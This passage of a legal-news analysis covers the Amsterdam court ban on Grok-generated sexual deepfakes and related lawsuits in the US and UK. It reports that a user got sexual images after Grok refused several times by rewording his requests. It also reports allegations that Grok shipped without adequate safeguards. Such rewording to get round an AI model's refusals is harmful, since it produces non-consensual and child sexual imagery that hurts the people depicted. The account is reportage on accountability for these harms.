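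Legal scholar Golunova (2026), summarizing the ruling in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, writes that the companies failed to show that their measures were effective. This is narrower than a finding that the measures had failed. The judge did not estimate how often Grok still undressed people, but the companies had claimed that this was impossible, so one video was enough to create serious doubt. A full trial with better data could reach a different conclusion.

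### The argument that users make the images

The companies also argued that users make the images and that Grok is only the tool they use. According to Cyprus Mail, xAI said at the hearing that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did.

The judge answered that a court can order a company to prevent something without first deciding who is liable for it. xAI controls what the image generator can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful pictures. The judge did not decide whether xAI is liable for the pictures alongside the users.

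Jahangir connects this reasoning with Russmedia, a December 2025 judgment in which the EU's highest court held platforms jointly responsible for sensitive personal data in users' posts. The Amsterdam court did not cite that case. It relied on the companies' privacy policies, which name xAI and the Irish company as responsible for the personal data of people in the Netherlands.

### What the order requires

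| Company | What the judge prohibited |
|---|---|
| xAI | Making or distributing sexual images that partly or wholly undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent |
| xAI | Making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing Grok-made CSAM in the Netherlands |
| X Corp. | Offering Grok within X while xAI breaches the ban on undressing |
| X Internet Unlimited Company | Offering Grok within X while xAI breaches either ban |

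Each company must also tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied. A company that disobeys owes €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million. The cap applies to each company separately, so together they could owe up to €30 million (PPC Land, 2026). The daily penalty is the same however many pictures are involved. Offlimits could enforce the order immediately, even if the companies appealed.

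The judge justified the penalties by citing the companies' flat denials, which did not fit the facts or the companies' own arguments. If the companies had made such images impossible, as they said, they would owe nothing.

The ban covers people whom Grok has "partially" undressed, while many of the criminal laws require visible intimate parts. The ban could therefore apply to some bikini edits. But the picture must also be sexual, and the judgment does not define "sexual".

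X can keep Grok on its platform as long as xAI obeys the bans. The judge imposed this condition because users can easily switch between Grok and X, and because X had not shown that it did more to stop such images from spreading than xAI did to stop them from being created. DutchNews' *Dutch ban Elon Musk's Grok undressing app over abusive images* (2026) found it unclear how the condition would work in practice. Read literally, it would require X to remove Grok if the standalone app undressed a Dutch resident in a photo, even if the user never posted the picture and X never learned of it.

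### Does the ban apply worldwide?

In its statement on the ruling, Offlimits (2026) reasoned that xAI may no longer offer undressing anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where victims live. DutchNews read the ban much more narrowly, as covering only pictures of Dutch residents that someone has spread in the Netherlands.

In the Dutch original of Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), the ban on undressing people in pictures covers only people who live in the Netherlands. xAI does not breach the order if Grok undresses a woman who lives in Canada. Offlimits had asked for a general ban that would "in any event" protect Dutch residents. The judge granted only the protection for residents and dismissed the rest, so Offlimits was not quite right to say that it had won all its claims.

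But this ban does not depend on where the user is, so a geoblock for Dutch users would not be enough. The judge explained that when X helps to spread such a picture of a Dutch person abroad, the harm still occurs in the Netherlands. The ban also covers making a picture, whether or not anyone spreads it.

xAI cannot tell from a photograph where someone lives. Unless it verifies residence or consent, the only reliable way to obey is to refuse such edits of real people everywhere. Offlimits is therefore right about the practical effect but overstates the legal ban. Its director, Robbert Hoving, was more accurate when he told the Dutch broadcaster RTL that the ban "could easily have global implications". To collect a penalty, Offlimits would need evidence about someone who lives in the Netherlands, and a test on a Canadian volunteer would not do.

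The ban on CSAM is limited to the Netherlands because the judge held that a Dutch court could not decide whether spreading pictures of invented people abroad was lawful. X Corp.'s condition covers only undressing for the same reason.

### After the judgment

No appeal, compliance letter or penalty payment appears to have become public by early December. xAI did not answer a request for comment from Cyprus Mail, and a spokesperson for X did not immediately reply to one from The Record for its article *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*.

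This silence is weak evidence of whether the companies complied. The order requires them to write to Offlimits, not to publish anything. It sets no deadline for the letter, although Jahangir reported one of ten working days. If xAI had disobeyed every day from 27 March, it would have reached its €10 million penalty cap in early July. The sexual deepfakes that WIRED found on Grok.com in June do not prove a breach, since none of the people shown was reported to live in the Netherlands.

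In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato also asked Britain's High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, which had produced sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). The court does not appear to have ruled.

### Private lawsuits in the United States

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January. She alleged that Grok was unsafe by design and had continued to produce sexualised images of her after she objected. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. That argument is about which court should hear the dispute, not whether Grok's safeguards worked. The status of the two suits in early December is unclear.

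Three teenagers from Tennessee sued on 16 March over sexual images of them that they say came from Grok. Their case depends less on the dispute over bikinis and revealing clothes, because the law and xAI's own rules already banned sexual images of children. In late July, *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US 'nudify' ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that xAI still faced a class action over child sexual abuse material, probably this one.

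### Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon

Baltimore sued on 25 March, according to Jahangir. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) names xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX, and asks for civil penalties and court orders under the city's consumer protection ordinance. The city accuses xAI of promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant while Grok made sexual images of people without their consent, according to giga.law's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*.

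For its consumer protection claim, Baltimore would have to prove only that what xAI told customers about safety was misleading in a way the ordinance prohibits, not that xAI could have blocked every image. X's public statements about its January measures could become evidence in a case like this if the products did not work as X described. No ruling in Baltimore's case appears to have been published.

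Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar suits on 23 November. The states accuse Musk's companies of promoting X and Grok as safe and of disregarding safety while building and releasing Grok, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, went further, saying in the state's press release that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). He said the company treated this lack as "a feature, not a bug" and promoted it as "spicy mode".

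This accusation could mean that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate and released Grok anyway, or that it wanted a product that would make such images. The first reading is easier to support because former insiders have described months of warnings.

The states would need evidence, such as internal messages, to show that managers accepted sexual images of people who had not agreed to them, and did so because the images attracted users. The existence of spicy mode is not enough, because permitting adult content does not mean permitting such images, and xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

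The January restrictions could help claimants, because they suggest that stronger safeguards had been possible all along, or the companies, which can present them as a responsible reaction to unexpected abuse. American courts generally do not let claimants use later safety improvements to prove earlier fault, but may allow them as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible.

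By early December, less than two weeks after the two states sued, no court had tested their claims. The company said in reply to the suits that it keeps adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics.

### xAI's own lawsuits

xAI has also gone to court itself, both to hold users responsible and to challenge a law. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, points out that xAI was at the same time facing suits that argued the opposite, that the company is responsible.

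xAI alleges that the man uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and had Grok turn them into sexual images and videos, according to the Hungarian news report *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt* (PCWPlus.hu). The company says that Grok refused several times and that he then reworded his requests.

This supports xAI's argument that some users deliberately work around its safeguards. But the company says his misuse ran from 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026, four weeks past the worldwide measures of 20 January. If any of his requests succeeded in those weeks, xAI's complaint would contradict the assurance its lawyers gave in Amsterdam. The news report does not date individual images.

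The same month, xAI sued Minnesota over a new state law against undressing tools. Stan reports that the company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers such tools. The law prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. It took effect on 1 August, but an appeals court had blocked it by 3 October, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

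That decision concerns the law, not the quality of Grok's filters, so it does not conflict with the Amsterdam ruling. xAI had told the Dutch judge that it shared Offlimits's aim of stopping non-consensual undressing. It can share that aim and still consider Minnesota's law too broad, but its lawsuit opposed a legal duty to prevent much the same thing.

| Case | Claim about Grok's safeguards | Position in early December 2026 |
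|---|---|---|
| Offlimits | The January measures do not reliably stop undressing or CSAM | Order of 26 March; no appeal or penalty known |
| Jess Asato | xAI must build in permanent safeguards | No ruling known |
| Ashley St. Clair | Grok was unsafe by design | Unclear; xAI sued her in Texas |
| Tennessee teenagers | Grok produced sexual images of them | No ruling known |
| Baltimore | The companies misled consumers about safety | No ruling known |
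| Virginia and Oregon | The companies knowingly left out necessary safeguards | Filed on 23 November |
| xAI against a user | The user got around the safeguards | No ruling known |
| xAI against Minnesota | The state may not ban such tools | Appeals court has blocked the law |

In April, SpaceX warned investors that the inquiries into sexually abusive AI images might limit its access to markets (The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). By August it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026). That is about ten times the maximum penalty in the Dutch case, but the sum also covers patent and other privacy disputes, so it does not show how much the company expects to pay over Grok's images.
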